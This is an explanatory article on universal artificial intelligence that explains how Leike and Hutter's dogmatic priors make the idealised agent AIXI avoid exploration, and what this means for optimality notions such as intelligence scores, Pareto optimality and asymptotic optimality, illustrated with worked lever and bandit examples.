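# Dogmatic Universal Priors: When an Agent's Fear of Exploring Is a Defect and When It Is a Safeguard

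## What are a universal prior, AIXI and exploration?

A dogmatic universal prior is a set of starting beliefs that makes a learning agent expect permanent punishment if it ever departs from one fixed way of behaving. The idea comes from universal artificial intelligence, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would learn and act in an unknown world. Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed such priors in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show how badly AIXI, the field's central model of an ideal agent, can behave when its starting beliefs are unfavorable. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

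### The agent and its environment

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data sent over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

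A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. In the universal theory, these probabilities can depend on the whole history, so an environment may behave one way for a thousand steps and then change, or respond to something the agent did at the start. Much of applied reinforcement learning instead assumes that only the latest observation and action affect what comes next.

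The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but a sum over an endless future can be infinite. Theorists avoid this by discounting, which means counting later rewards for less. Under geometric discounting, the most common kind, each step counts for a fixed fraction γ of the step before it. The value of a policy is then the expected discounted sum of future rewards, scaled to the range of a single reward:

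V = expected value of (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the next reward makes up 10 per cent of the total weight and the one after it 9 per cent, while the first 29 rewards together make up about 95 per cent. An agent that receives 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5. An agent has a value of 0 in what is called hell, where it receives the lowest possible reward forever, whatever it does. It has a value of 1 in what is called heaven, where it receives the highest possible reward forever.

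### Learning by weighing environments

An agent that knows its environment only has to plan. A Bayesian agent that doesn't know its environment keeps a list of candidates, each with a weight that expresses how strongly the agent believes in it. The starting weights are the prior. The agent predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the candidates' predictions. Theorists call this average a mixture and write it as ξ (xi).

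The weights change with experience. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the rule for a candidate ν (the Greek letter nu) after the agent receives an observation and reward e:

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × ν(e) / ξ(e)

A candidate gains weight if it assigned what happened a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one.

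Suppose an agent has one lever and two candidate environments. In environment A the lever pays 1 with probability 0.8, in environment B with probability 0.4, and otherwise it pays nothing. The agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each environment, so the mixture gives a payout probability of 0.6. If the first pull pays, the weight of A rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and the weight of B falls to about 0.33. The mixture now gives the next payout a probability of about 0.67. A second payout moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. If the third pull pays nothing, which is three times as likely in B as in A, the weights move back to about 0.57 and 0.43.

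Because the rule only multiplies, a candidate that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero, however much evidence later supports it. An agent that considers only A and B can therefore never discover that it is in a third environment.

### All computable environments

A universal prior guards against this by assigning a positive weight to every computable environment, with weights that add up to at most 1. (Strictly, it covers the slightly larger class of "lower semicomputable" environments, whose probabilities a program can approach from below without ever establishing how close it has come.) The universal mixture, written ξ from here on, is the single predictive distribution obtained by averaging all these environments by their prior weights.

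The definition asks only that every weight be positive, and leaves open how large each should be. The standard choice is

weight of ν = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program gets roughly one in a billion. Each extra bit halves the weight. Leike and Hutter also describe another route to an equivalent mixture: feed random bits to a universal computer as its program, and take the probability that it produces the observations in question. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs again dominate.

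Ray Solomonoff proposed this way of learning in the 1960s, for prediction only. It keeps every explanation that fits the evidence while favouring the simple ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents the theory and its philosophical background for non-specialists.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The reference machine is the universal Turing machine whose program lengths determine K. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any suitably encoded program. The choice of reference machine determines which environments count as simple and so receive more weight. An environment that takes thousands of bits to describe on one machine may take five bits on another whose designer built that environment in. Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight to the question of which machine to use.

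### Why prediction tolerates a bad machine and action may not

The choice of universal machine does limited harm to prediction because of the invariance theorem, which is restated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). For any two universal machines, there is a constant c such that the complexity of every string on one machine is within c bits of its complexity on the other. This holds because each machine can run the other's programs once it has read a translator, whose length is the same for every program.

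Leike turns this into a count of errors. When an n-bit program generates an infinite sequence, a predictor that uses Solomonoff's mixture makes at most about 1.4n wrong guesses in total. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 1,400 errors. If another machine needs a 500-bit translator to run the same program, the bound rises by at most about 700 errors, to 2,100. As Leike points out, the constant can be very large, so no guarantee about a finite stretch of the sequence holds for every machine. But the predictor still succeeds in the long run, even with a terrible machine.

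The predictor succeeds because it sees the next symbol regardless of what it guessed, and each wrong guess lowers the weight of the hypotheses that led to it. An agent that acts may never get this correction, because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If it always turns left, its history contains no evidence about what it would have found on the right, except what it can infer from events on the left.

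In on-policy learning, an agent learns the value of the policy it is following. In off-policy learning, it follows one policy and learns the value of another. Leike proves that a Bayesian agent succeeds at on-policy learning if the true environment is among its candidates, meaning that its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth with probability 1. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for policies the agent does not follow. The agent may underestimate a much better policy, avoid it, and so never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

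Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI without further assumptions about the reference machine, because a bias in AIXI's prior can last forever. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also notes that the choice of machine may matter in practice, although theorists often treat it as irrelevant in the limit.

### AIXI and exploration

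AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value under a universal mixture. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as "a clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". For each action it could take, AIXI considers every observation and reward that could follow, each weighted by its probability under the mixture. For each of those outcomes it considers the best next action, and so on into the future. It then takes the first action of the best plan.

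No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, and Aslanides and colleagues present AIXI and its relatives as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms. AIXI is also optimal only in a narrow sense. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments when the average is weighted by AIXI's own prior. In any particular environment, another agent may do better.

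Exploration means taking an action for what it may teach, even though another action looks better on present beliefs. Practical algorithms often add exploration as a separate rule, such as having the agent occasionally act at random. AIXI has no such rule. Its planning tree already includes what the agent could later do with the knowledge it gains, so AIXI explores exactly when, under its prior updated on the history so far, the expected benefit of exploring outweighs the reward it gives up. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough.

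Adding a second lever shows how this works. The agent knows that the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns the good case a weight of 0.2. For the next pull alone, left is better because the right lever's expected reward is only 0.2. But trying the right lever once would reveal which case is true. With probability 0.2, the agent finds a reward of 1 that it can collect forever, which has a value of 1. With probability 0.8, it gets nothing for one step and then returns to the left lever, which has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 when γ = 0.9. The expected value of trying is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56, which is more than 0.5, so the agent explores.

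If the weight of the good case is lowered to 0.05, the expected value of trying the right lever falls to about 0.48, and the agent stays with the left lever forever. Both candidates make the same prediction about the left lever, so the update rule multiplies each weight by exactly 1, and after a million pulls the good case still has a weight of 0.05. The break-even weight is 1/11, or about 0.09. Given two agents with the same evidence and the same method of reasoning, one just above that weight will try the right lever and one just below it never will, even if the right lever is in fact the good one.

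So far, the agent has lost only a single step's reward on a bad try. A trap is a state from which the value lost by entering it can never be recovered, and hell is the extreme case. If the bad version of the right lever sends the agent to hell, the expected value of trying the lever equals the weight of the good case. That weight must now be above 0.5 for the agent to try, rather than above 1/11, so an agent with a weight of 0.2 would now refuse.

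Researchers often rule out traps by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other. But the class of all computable environments contains many traps, including some that no learning method can avoid. Leike repeats Hutter's example of two environments with the same two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to hell and the second to heaven, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence. Whichever action it chooses, it misses out on a full unit of reward at every step from then on in one of the environments.

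In such a world, an agent has only its prior for judging which actions to avoid. Theorists have mostly regarded the resulting reluctance to explore as a shortcoming. Aslanides and colleagues list among AIXI's flaws that it does not in general explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, which would require its value to approach the best still attainable in every environment. The agent that gives the good case a probability of 0.2 refuses to touch the right lever for fear of hell. If the lever in fact pays 1, the agent loses half of the reward it could have had, forever. If the lever leads to hell, the refusal preserves all the reward it has. The agent collects the same 0.5 either way and never finds out which world it was in. A dogmatic prior produces this refusal on purpose, to protect a policy that someone chose in advance, which raises the question of whether a prior that makes an agent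 afraid to explore is an error or a protection.

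## How does a dogmatic prior keep an agent from ever exploring?

The agent refused to risk hell when it gave the good case a weight of 0.2, but it would have pulled the lever at a weight of 0.6. A dogmatic prior sets in advance how much weight the agent gives to the possibility that departing from the designer's policy will have a good outcome. The designer can choose any level to keep this weight below, and nothing the agent experiences while following the policy can raise it above that level.

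Leike and Hutter chose the name "dogmatic prior" because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary "dogmatic ideology". The ideology is the default policy π, which may be clever or foolish as long as a computer can carry it out. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2015) uses the example of a "lazy" policy, an endless loop that does nothing.

In Theorem 7, Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any number ε (epsilon) greater than 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. If the agent has followed π so far, and π's expected value under ξ from here on is above ε, then π's next action is the only optimal action under ξ′. AIXI always takes an optimal action, so an AIXI that uses ξ′ follows π.

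### The punishing environment

The proof begins with a single environment, ν. As long as every action so far matches π, ν gives each observation and reward the same probability that ξ does. At the first action that doesn't match, ν becomes hell, meaning that from that step on it returns a reward of 0 and a fixed, blank observation, whatever the agent does.

The construction works only if ν belongs to the class of environments that a universal prior covers. A program for ν must compute what π would do, compare it with what the agent did, and otherwise imitate ξ. It can compute what π would do because π is computable, which is why the theorem needs that condition. It can imitate ξ because ξ is itself a member of the class.

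The threat lasts because ν makes the same forecasts as ξ about everything that happens under the default policy, so no event under that policy can count against ν more than against ξ. Suppose a designer had instead put a heavy weight on a world in which the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever leads to hell. The first time the left lever gave 0.4, that world's weight would drop to zero, and the agent would lose its fear of the right lever.

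### Why the new prior is still universal

The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The mixture ξ′ is still universal, because every weight stays positive and the total stays below 1. An environment with weight w in ξ has weight at least (ε/2)w in ξ′, so with ε = 0.01, each old weight shrinks to one two-hundredth of its former size. The environment ν, which already had a small weight in ξ, receives an extra ½. The total is then at most ½ + ε/2, or 0.505 in this case, which the definition allows. Leike and Hutter prove a general lemma that anyone can shrink a universal mixture, add a large weight on one chosen environment, and still have a universal mixture.

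The shortfall from 1 doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because these depend only on the weights' relative sizes. The ratio that matters is ½ to ε/2, or 1 to ε, so the smaller ε is, the more the punishing environment dominates.

The agent therefore still considers the true environment possible, but if it follows π, it never collects the evidence that would reduce the excess weight on ν.

### Why experience leaves the balance unchanged

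Under the default policy, ν and ξ assign the same probability to each observation and reward. A mixture of the two does too, so the update rule multiplies both weights by 1.

The exact weights follow from the same fact. Let h be any history in which the agent has followed π, and let ν(h) and ξ(h) be the probabilities of its observations and rewards under each component. Then

weight of ν after h = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

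weight of ξ after h = (ε/2)ξ(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = ε/(1 + ε)

Because ν(h) = ξ(h), the probability of the history cancels, whether the history is ten steps long or ten billion.

The agent still learns a great deal. As evidence arrives, the weights of individual environments in ξ shift, and the forecasts of ν shift with them. An agent whose default policy is to sit still and watch the weather, for example, can become excellent at forecasting it. Only its beliefs about what would happen if it left the default policy remain as the designer set them.

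Indirect evidence doesn't help either. Suppose the agent watches another robot pull the untried lever and collect a reward of 1 every time. This may raise the lever's value under ξ almost to 1. But ν copies ξ, so both assigned the same probability to these observations, and their relative weights don't change. Under ν, the lever still sends this agent to hell, even though it is safe for the other robot.

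### Comparing the two actions

The remaining step uses the fact that a policy's value under a mixture is the average of its values under the components, weighted by their current weights.

If the agent keeps to the default policy π, it expects the same rewards under ν as under ξ. π therefore has the same value under the dogmatic prior ξ′ as under ξ, and this value is above ε by assumption.

If the agent takes any other action, its value under ν is 0. Its value under ξ can't exceed 1, because no single reward exceeds 1. The average is then at most

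(1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε and every alternative is worth less, so the agent follows π. The same comparison applies at the next step, and at each step after that for as long as the assumption about π's value holds.

Suppose ε = 0.01, the default has an expected value of 0.3, and an untried action would in fact give a reward of 1 at every step forever. The weight of ν is 1/1.01, or about 0.9901, and the weight of ξ is about 0.0099. Even if ξ assigned probability 1 to that reward, the agent would value the untried action at no more than about 0.0099. It values the default at least 30 times as much, so it stays with the default and misses out on 0.7 at every step. The agent would consider the untried action worthwhile only if ε were above 3/7, or about 0.43.

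The agent would learn immediately whether the action leads to hell by trying it once. In the first lever example, this was a reason to explore, because a bad try lost only one step and the agent could then go back. Here, an agent that finds itself in hell cannot use what it has learned. The information is useful only if the action does not lead to hell, which the agent considers 1 per cent likely.

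The agent's choice not to explore is optimal under its prior, and Leike and Hutter stress that the amount of exploration varies greatly between priors. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, a Bayesian agent eventually decides that the expected payoff doesn't justify more exploration. With a dogmatic prior, it can decide this before its first action and never explore.

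### When the fear lapses

The guarantee holds only while the default's expected value under ξ is above ε. Once that value falls to ε or below, the agent may leave the default, depending on the value of the best alternative under ξ. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the default's value has fallen to 0.005. If the best alternative has a value of 0.9 under ξ, the agent values it at about 0.0089 and leaves the default. If the best alternative has a value of 0.4, the agent values it at about 0.004 and does not leave immediately.

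The condition depends on expected future rewards, so the agent won't abandon the default after a few bad steps unless it has learned to expect the bad results to continue. Even rare rewards can be enough to keep it following the default. A default that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.02 at each step, and 0 otherwise, has a value of 0.02, which is twice the threshold. In Leike and Hutter's example of a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm whose expected reward is above zero, because the designer can always choose a small enough ε.

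A very short horizon can also remove the deterrent. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The default policy gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of one third. A far-sighted AIXI whose prior protects this policy keeps to it, and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. But an AIXI that cares only about the next reward learns to predict the sequence, because the prospect of later punishment doesn't deter it.

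This happens because the short-sighted agent judges the default one guess at a time. Once it has learned that the default's next guess will almost certainly be wrong, the default's value on that step is below ε. The other guess might give a reward of 1, and the agent ignores the endless zero rewards that could follow. The escape depends on the default having such nearly worthless steps. If the default is a lever that gives a reward of 0.3 on every pull, even an agent with a one-step horizon stays with it. The alternative is again worth at most 0.0099, because ν also gives no reward on the step when the agent departs.

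The fear is also easy to refute if something makes the agent depart. After a departure, ν assigns probability 1 to a reward of 0 with a blank observation. Any other outcome, including a reward of 0 with a different observation, permanently reduces the weight of ν to zero. From then on, the agent behaves exactly as AIXI would with the original mixture ξ.

The agent will not run this test itself while the guarantee holds, so something outside it must force the action, such as a motor fault or an operator who takes over the controls. Suppose a fault makes the agent of the worked example pull the untried lever, and it receives a reward of 1. The agent had valued the lever at no more than 0.0099, but its valuation now depends only on ξ and may be close to 1. If it receives the predicted reward of 0 instead, it becomes more confident in ν. For example, if ξ had given that outcome a probability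 of 0.1, the weight of ν would rise from about 0.990 to about 0.999.

A designer could try to make the threat harder to refute by delaying the punishment. The same lemma allows an environment that copies ξ for ten steps after a departure and then turns into hell. A single good reward would no longer disprove it. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten rewards carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, so an agent that expected 1 at each of those steps would value the departure at about 0.65 or more and give up a default worth 0.3. ν deters this agent because it punishes immediately, which also makes it easy to refute.

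Finally, the construction needs a class of environments that contains hells. Leike and Hutter note that it fails in one important class, ergodic Markov decision processes, if the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. In these environments, only the latest observation and action matter ("Markov") and every state remains reachable ("ergodic"). A prior has no hell to favour because the agent can recover from any detour, and the further ahead it looks, the less the detour matters. Leike and Hutter cite an earlier theorem of Hutter's, which shows that a Bayes-optimal agent's value approaches the best possible value in this setting.

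### A punishing copy for every environment

The proof above relies on an environment that copies the entire mixture. This works for the class AIXI uses, but many other classes don't contain their own mixtures. In his 2016 thesis, Leike adapted the construction to work without such an environment.

The thesis pairs each environment with a punishing copy of its own. The copy behaves exactly like the original while the agent follows π, and it turns into hell at the first departure. The new prior multiplies all the original weights by ε and gives the remaining 1 − ε to the copies, in proportion to the weights of their originals. If ρ is the mixture of all the copies, the result is

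ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ

The one-lever example from the previous section shows how an agent with this prior learns. The lever pays with a probability of 0.8 in environment A and 0.4 in environment B, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. Suppose the default policy is to keep pulling the lever, another action is available, and ε is 0.01. A and B now start with a weight of 0.005 each, and their punishing copies with 0.495 each. When the first pull pays, A rises to about 0.0067 and its copy to 0.66, while B falls to about 0.0033 and its copy to 0.33. The agent has learned that A is twice as likely as B, but each copy still has 99 times the weight of its original, and further pulls will never change that ratio.

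The comparison of values is then the same as before, except that the copies have a combined weight of exactly 1 − ε, so a departure has a value of at most ε, or 0.01 in the example instead of 0.0099. The fear is just as easy to refute, since any departure that isn't followed by the predicted hell rules out all the copies at once.

### Imitating any policy

Since the designer can choose any computable policy as the default, the theorem implies that AIXI can be made to perform almost exactly like any such policy. Leike and Hutter show in Corollary 8 of their paper that, for any computable policy and any tolerance, however small, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI's value differs from that policy's value by less than the tolerance in every environment, including those that no computer could simulate.

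The default policy's expected value could eventually fall below ε, and the proof uses discounting to handle this. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.05, only the first 29 steps matter, because all later rewards together carry less than 5 per cent of the weight. The number of possible histories over those steps is finite, though often very large. If each step can bring four different combinations of observation and reward, about 3 × 10¹⁷ histories are consistent with a given policy. The policy's expected value under ξ is above zero in each of them, because a universal mixture always assigns some probability to future rewards. Since there are finitely many of these values, one is the smallest, and the designer sets ε below it. AIXI then copies the policy for all 29 steps, and its later actions can change the total by less than 0.05.

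Corollary 9 covers an agent with a finite lifetime, meaning one that gives no weight to rewards after some step m. For any policy, there is a universal mixture under which that policy's action is the only optimal one at every step until m, as long as the agent has followed the policy so far. The policy need not be computable as a whole, since a finite table can list everything it does in the first m steps. Leike and Hutter use these corollaries to show that a standard measure of machine intelligence depends on the choice of prior.

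They also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime, which spoils AIXI's behaviour in a different way. Suppose the agent can pull a left lever, which gives a reward of 0.3, or a right lever, which gives 1. The reference machine begins each program by reading m random bits, one for each step of the agent's life. Whenever a bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action at that step for the other one before passing it on. Each lever now has an expected reward of 0.65, because each pull is equally likely to count as left or right.

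Under the indifference prior, the agent believes that its actions make no difference to its rewards, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The agent has no reason to explore or to fear exploring. A dogmatic prior instead makes one policy the best, and a designer needs a different prior for each policy. A single indifference prior makes all policies equal, but only for a lifetime fixed in advance. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the result no longer holds.

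Meulemans and colleagues extend the idea of dogmatic beliefs to several agents that learn about one another. They study subjective equilibria, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In repeated games with known payoffs, ordinary Bayesian agents in such an equilibrium behave as they would in some Nash equilibrium, where each policy is the best response to what the others actually do. This need not be true when the agents are also uncertain about the rewards and see only part of what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any multi-agent environment, is then a subjective equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, two traders could refuse each other's offers forever, each convinced that a single trade would bring ruin, and neither would ever see evidence to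 the contrary. Meulemans and colleagues note that the prospect of learning something useful is often too weak an incentive to overcome a belief in catastrophe.

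## Why do optimality theorists count such priors as bad?

An agent with a dogmatic prior reasons correctly from its beliefs, and given those beliefs, keeping to the default policy is its best choice. Anyone who calls the prior bad therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Earlier proofs that AIXI is optimal in several senses might have supplied one, but Leike and Hutter found that each sense either depends on the prior or applies to every policy.

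### Scoring an agent across all environments

In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all computable environments, with simple environments counting for more. The score of a policy π, written Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments ν of (weight of ν) × (value of π in ν)

The weights come from a universal prior, so the score is the policy's value under the universal mixture. It lies strictly between 0 and 1 because the class contains a heaven, where every policy gets full reward, and a hell, where every policy gets none. If the measure uses AIXI's own mixture, AIXI gets the highest score by definition. Leike and Hutter asked what happens if the measure uses a different mixture.

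Their Corollary 13, titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", keeps the measure fixed and changes the agent. It shows that for any tolerance, however small, some universal prior makes AIXI score within that tolerance of the lowest possible score. An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. No computer can run that agent exactly, but a program can store its first k actions in a table and do anything afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a table of 44 steps brings the program's score within 0.01 of the minimum. A dogmatic prior can use this program as its default policy, and AIXI will then copy it closely enough to score within 0.01 of the program's score. So AIXI can score within 0.02 of the minimum even though it tries to maximise reward.

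Corollary 14 keeps the agent fixed and changes the measure. For any given AIXI, the new measure gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which that agent's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. That AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

According to Corollary 15, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy "do nothing". Suppose doing nothing scores 0.3 under the original mixture and the best policy scores 0.9. Under a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 that protects doing nothing, doing nothing still scores 0.3, but any policy that acts on the first step scores at most 0.01. The maximum falls to about 0.3, so doing nothing comes very close to it.

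AIXI still scores highest when intelligence is measured with AIXI's own prior. But calling it the most intelligent agent then means only that it is best under that prior, and a lazy policy can score close to the maximum under another. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition doesn't use the prior's weights, so changing the prior doesn't change which policies are Pareto optimal. However, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the standard can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

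Suppose one agent always pulls a left lever that gives a reward of 0.3, and a challenger always pulls a right lever that gives 1. The challenger does better here, but to deprive the first agent of Pareto optimality, it must also do at least as well in every other computable environment. In one of those environments, pulling the left lever first leads to heaven and pulling the right lever first leads to hell, so the first agent has a value of 1 and the challenger has a value of 0. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" because it defends a policy against a challenger.

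The same defence works for two policies that agree at first. If they can make the same choices for ten steps and then choose differently, the buddy environment first produces the observations and rewards that lead to that point. It then sends the agent to heaven if it takes the first policy's action and to hell otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy still finishes ahead by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

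Every policy has a buddy environment against every challenger, so every policy is Pareto optimal. The buddy is computable even if the policy isn't, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. It also has only finitely many states, so the result still holds for much smaller classes of environments.

A buddy environment punishes departures from a chosen policy, much like the central environment in a dogmatic prior. A designer has to give the punishing environment a large weight to make AIXI follow the policy. Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights, so the existence of buddy environments is enough to make it trivial.

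### Failures on easy tasks

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's success depends on its prior, even if we drop universal standards and ask only that it succeed at familiar kinds of task. They describe a predictor that gets only every third bit right, an agent that stays with a poor bandit arm, and an AIXI that gets stuck in a loop of a Markov decision process because the loop yields some reward. For example, a delivery robot might circle between two rooms for a small reward on each lap and never open the door to a third.

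Much simpler agents do well on some of these tasks. In a bandit problem, an agent can pull a random arm with probability 1/t at step t and otherwise pull the arm with the best average reward so far. Its value approaches the best possible value, so it outperforms an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power but an unlucky prior.

The ideal agent fails even though it learns to predict the results of its own actions. In the sequence task, each reward also reveals whether the guess was right, and therefore what the bit was. The agent can be almost certain which bit comes next and still guess the other one, because it expects endless punishment for the correct guess.

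### Approaching the best attainable value

Asymptotic optimality is a more useful standard, because it depends on no prior and not every policy meets it. It concerns the gap between V*, the best value still attainable after the history so far, and V, the value of the agent's own policy from the same point. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions:

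- A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap V* − V approaches zero.
- A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average of the gap over all steps so far approaches zero.

If the environment or the policy involves chance, this must happen with probability 1.

Suppose one lever always gives 1, another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it doesn't converge to zero and the agent isn't strongly optimal in this environment. But the agent makes only 20 such mistakes in its first million steps, and the average gap over that time is about 0.00002. The agent is weakly optimal here, because the weak version allows infinitely many mistakes if they become rare enough.

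Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal and extended the result to any static prior, meaning one that the agent updates on evidence but never replaces. Lattimore and Hutter take the result to mean that no Bayesian agent with such a prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because the agent eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, since researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

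Orseau's result covers sensible priors too, so one cannot answer the case against dogmatic priors by saying that Leike and Hutter rigged theirs and that a sensible prior would cause no trouble.

An environment with a safe action and an exploratory one illustrates the reason. The safe action gives 0.5 at every step. The exploratory action starts a detour without reward, and a detour that starts at step t is so long that the agent's value at that point is at most 1/t. If a Bayesian agent started detours infinitely often, the value it expects at the start of a detour would have to fall towards zero, because its estimate of its own value becomes accurate. But the agent always keeps some weight on the true environment. If that weight is at least 0.02, the agent values the safe action at 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 or more. Once it expects less than 0.01 from a detour, it won't start another, so it starts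 only finitely many.

A second environment is identical until some time after the last detour, when the exploratory action starts to give 1 at every step. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, so it never discovers the change, and its value stays 0.5 below the best attainable value forever. This argument requires only a positive weight on the true environment, which every universal prior provides.

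### Settling on the worse arm

The economist Michael Rothschild had described a similar problem in a much simpler setting in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). A shop can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at either. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it has a positive probability of settling permanently on the less profitable price.

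A version with one familiar lever shows how this happens. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.8 if the lever is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The agent initially considers the two cases equally likely and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each 1 from the right lever multiplies the odds that it is good by 4, and each 0 divides them by 4.

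The agent begins with the right lever. If failures outnumber payouts by one, the good case has a weight of 0.2, and continuing is worth about 0.51. If they outnumber payouts by two, the weight is 1/17, and continuing is worth about 0.47. The agent then switches to the left lever, which gives it no information about the right one, so it never returns.

A good lever produces such a run of bad luck with probability 1/16. One agent in 16 gives up a good lever and loses 0.3 at every step from then on, even though it started with an even-handed prior and no fear of hell. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 keeps pulling the lever until failures outnumber payouts by three, which happens with probability 1/64. A higher discount factor reduces the risk further, but no fixed value below 1 removes it.

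### When Bayesian agents do explore enough

The risk disappears if the agent's horizon keeps growing, meaning that it looks further ahead as it gets older. The agent that abandoned the right lever still gives the good case a weight of 1/17. As its horizon grows, the possible loss from a few more tries shrinks relative to what a good lever would yield. The minimum weight that justifies another try therefore eventually falls below 1/17, and the agent returns to the lever.

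Bandit problems are the simplest ergodic Markov decision processes. Leike and Hutter note that Hutter proved a Bayesian agent strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes if its horizon grows without bound.

Both conditions are necessary. With geometric discounting, the horizon doesn't grow, and a suitably skewed prior can keep the agent on a poor policy even though it could recover from any mistake. The agent must also consider only ergodic environments from the start. If the environments it considers include hells, it can remain afraid of them in a world that has none.

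### Adding exploration

AIXI considers every computable environment, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Theorists make an agent asymptotically optimal in such a large class by adding exploration that it would not choose based on its prior alone.

Lattimore and Hutter do this with random bursts. Their agent goes through a fixed list of deterministic environments and acts on the first one that fits everything it has seen. At step n, it has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. On average, it starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps and explores for roughly 100 steps in all. The bursts never stop, so the agent can discover late changes in its environment, and they grow longer, so it can find rewards that appear only after a long series of unpromising actions. The share of time they take up still shrinks to zero. With geometric discounting, this agent is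 weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

Here, however, looking further ahead can make weak optimality impossible. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for one discount function under which the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Such an agent would have to explore repeatedly, each time for a fixed share of its life so far, so the average gap would never vanish.

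BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores on purpose instead of at random. It calculates the expected information gain of each plan, which is how much the plan is expected to change the weights of the candidate environments. If the highest gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time, the agent follows the most informative plan for as many steps as matter under its discounting. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whatever the reference machine.

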